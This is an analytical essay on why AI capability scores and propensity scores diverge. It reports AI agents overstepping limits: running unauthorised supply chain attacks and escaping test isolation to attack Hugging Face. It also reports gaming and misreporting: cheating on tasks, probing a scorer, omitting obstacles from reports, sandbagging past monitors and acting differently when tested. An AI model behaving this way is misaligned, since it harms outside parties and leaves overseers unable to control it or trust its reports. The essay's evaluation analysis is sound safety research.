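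In other tests that AISI reported the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. Every model it tested did so at least sometimes.

AISI then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that touched no live systems, again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and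 got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never asked, so judging the models only by how often they sought permission would have made Astra look the best behaved.

These percentages don't measure propensity alone, because completing an attack also takes ability. If Astra finishes 90% of the attacks it starts and GPT-5.6 Sol finishes 30%, they started attacks in 32% and 21% of runs, a much smaller difference. Astra probably finishes a larger share of its attacks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra, with its safeguards disabled, took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But ability may not explain the whole gap, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than OpenAI's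 earlier models. Separate figures for attempts and completions would show how much of the gap is due to propensity.

By contrast, OpenAI's safety overview describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In OpenAI's own simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

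Both sets of results could be right, because OpenAI's large simulation used its staff's ordinary coding work, whereas AISI gave the models a cyberattack to carry out. An agent might respect limits in routine jobs but overstep them when the task is hard and it has the tools to attack other systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. A propensity score therefore means little without a description of the test conditions, as does a capability score without a description of the harness.

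### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's propensities. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Neither a general score nor a profile of planning horizon, transfer and adaptability measures these behaviours.

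OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing what it had done, so OpenAI may not have fully fixed how its models report their work.

### Access and safeguards in the Hugging Face incident

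In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

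If METR is right about the motive, the test partly caused the attempt. An agent that attacks a company to learn how its work will be scored might not do so in a job without scoring. But much training and paid work is scored in some way.

A capability profile could have helped testers assess part of the risk. Hacking tests had already shown that models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Scores for execution length and adaptability might also have helped testers judge whether the agents could sustain an attack and work around obstacles. But no ability score could have shown that the agents would attack Hugging Face, or that their isolation had a weakness.

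A profile of one agent can also badly understate what many agents will achieve. Suppose each agent has a 1-in-500 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. A tester who watches one agent will almost certainly see it fail, but there is a 91% chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents gets out. If the agents can communicate, the one that got out can then tell the others how.

Models can also gain access by accident. OpenAI describes a separate case in which Irregular, a company that tests its models, told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target also shared its name with a real website, and one model attacked that website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. The attack required only a basic security flaw and no tendency to exceed instructions, so neither a capability score nor a propensity score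 would have given much warning.

Access is also among the easiest factors to change after a test. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Safeguards are less certain to work. In AISI's case, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI then contained it within about an hour, but says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attempts from succeeding. Safeguards can hinder defenders too. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, to analyse the attack because restrictions on leading American models impeded the work.

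When attackers can keep trying, a small improvement in a safeguard can greatly increase the number of attempts they need. OpenAI reports in its system card that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material from outside sources rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts are independent, an attacker who previously needed 18 attempts for an even chance of success would now need about 330, roughly eighteen times as many.

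Some of the abilities in a profile might be related to propensity. AISI attributes the agent's unsanctioned actions partly to its persistence in looking for a way through a difficult task. Kwa and colleagues found that older models often failed long tasks because they gave up too early. Training models not to give up early should lengthen their time horizons, but it might also lead them to try forbidden routes when the permitted ones fail. Researchers could test this by checking whether, among models with equal general scores, those with longer time horizons take unsanctioned actions more often.

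### Separating propensity from general ability

Testers wouldn't need to measure safer behaviour separately if it were just a by-product of general ability. But a safety benchmark can measure general ability by mistake, as the bias test BBQ seems to. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) showed that apparent progress in safety can be hard to separate from progress in general ability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks of agent safety, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only 18 models had results on all of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and too few had AgentDojo results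 to include that benchmark in the main comparison.

The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, far below the 0.73 that Epoch AI found for capability benchmarks. At 0.22, a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for only about 5% of the variation in its rank on another. Wang and colleagues found no common factor stronger than chance would produce, but with only 18 models, they don't rule one out. They also stress that the benchmarks test different behaviours, so disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But a company could change which model looks safest by choosing a different benchmark.

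An earlier result from a small sample had proved misleading. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge seemed less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

Some scores also depended on ability or on the scoring rule. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89) but correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm gives a failed attempt at harm the same credit as a refusal, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that called every record unsafe would get

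F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, although the program can't tell safe from unsafe at all.

Wang and colleagues next compared the models' scores on two tests of knowledge with their behaviour in other tests. Models that knew more did better at simulated customer service (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 in a larger set of 40 models, so it may be mostly due to chance, but neither result is evidence that more capable models reliably behave better. Models with similar knowledge scores also behaved differently depending on which company had built them, though each company contributed only a few models.

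One propensity, compliance with harmful requests, appeared consistently in two tests. After adjustment for knowledge, AgentHarm safety correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. This is evidence that testers can measure that tendency, but not safety in general. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and differences in agentic ability could explain part of the correlation because the adjustment removed only knowledge.

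### How far capability tests can set a limit

People who favour measuring capability can reply that ability sets a limit on harm. A model that can't complete an attack poses no risk by that route, however often it tries. A propensity of zero would be equally reassuring but is much harder to establish. If a model attempts no attacks in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence), or 3,000 attempts in a million jobs. To show that the stronger model in the example attempts an attack in no more than 1 job in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 tests without an attempt.

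A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. AISI considers this the main limitation of its simulation with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, by running it without the developer's filters and retraining it to refuse less. OpenAI now encrypts its saved copies of Astra, which makes theft harder, but a company can't recall weights it has published.

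The limit set by a capability test is only as good as the test and its harness. Models might also hide what they can do. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. Even an accurate limit offers little help in choosing between models that are all capable of the harm.

Propensity tests don't yet give a single number either. GPT-6 Astra oversteps more than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation but less in OpenAI's tests, and nobody has shown which result better predicts its behaviour when customers use it.
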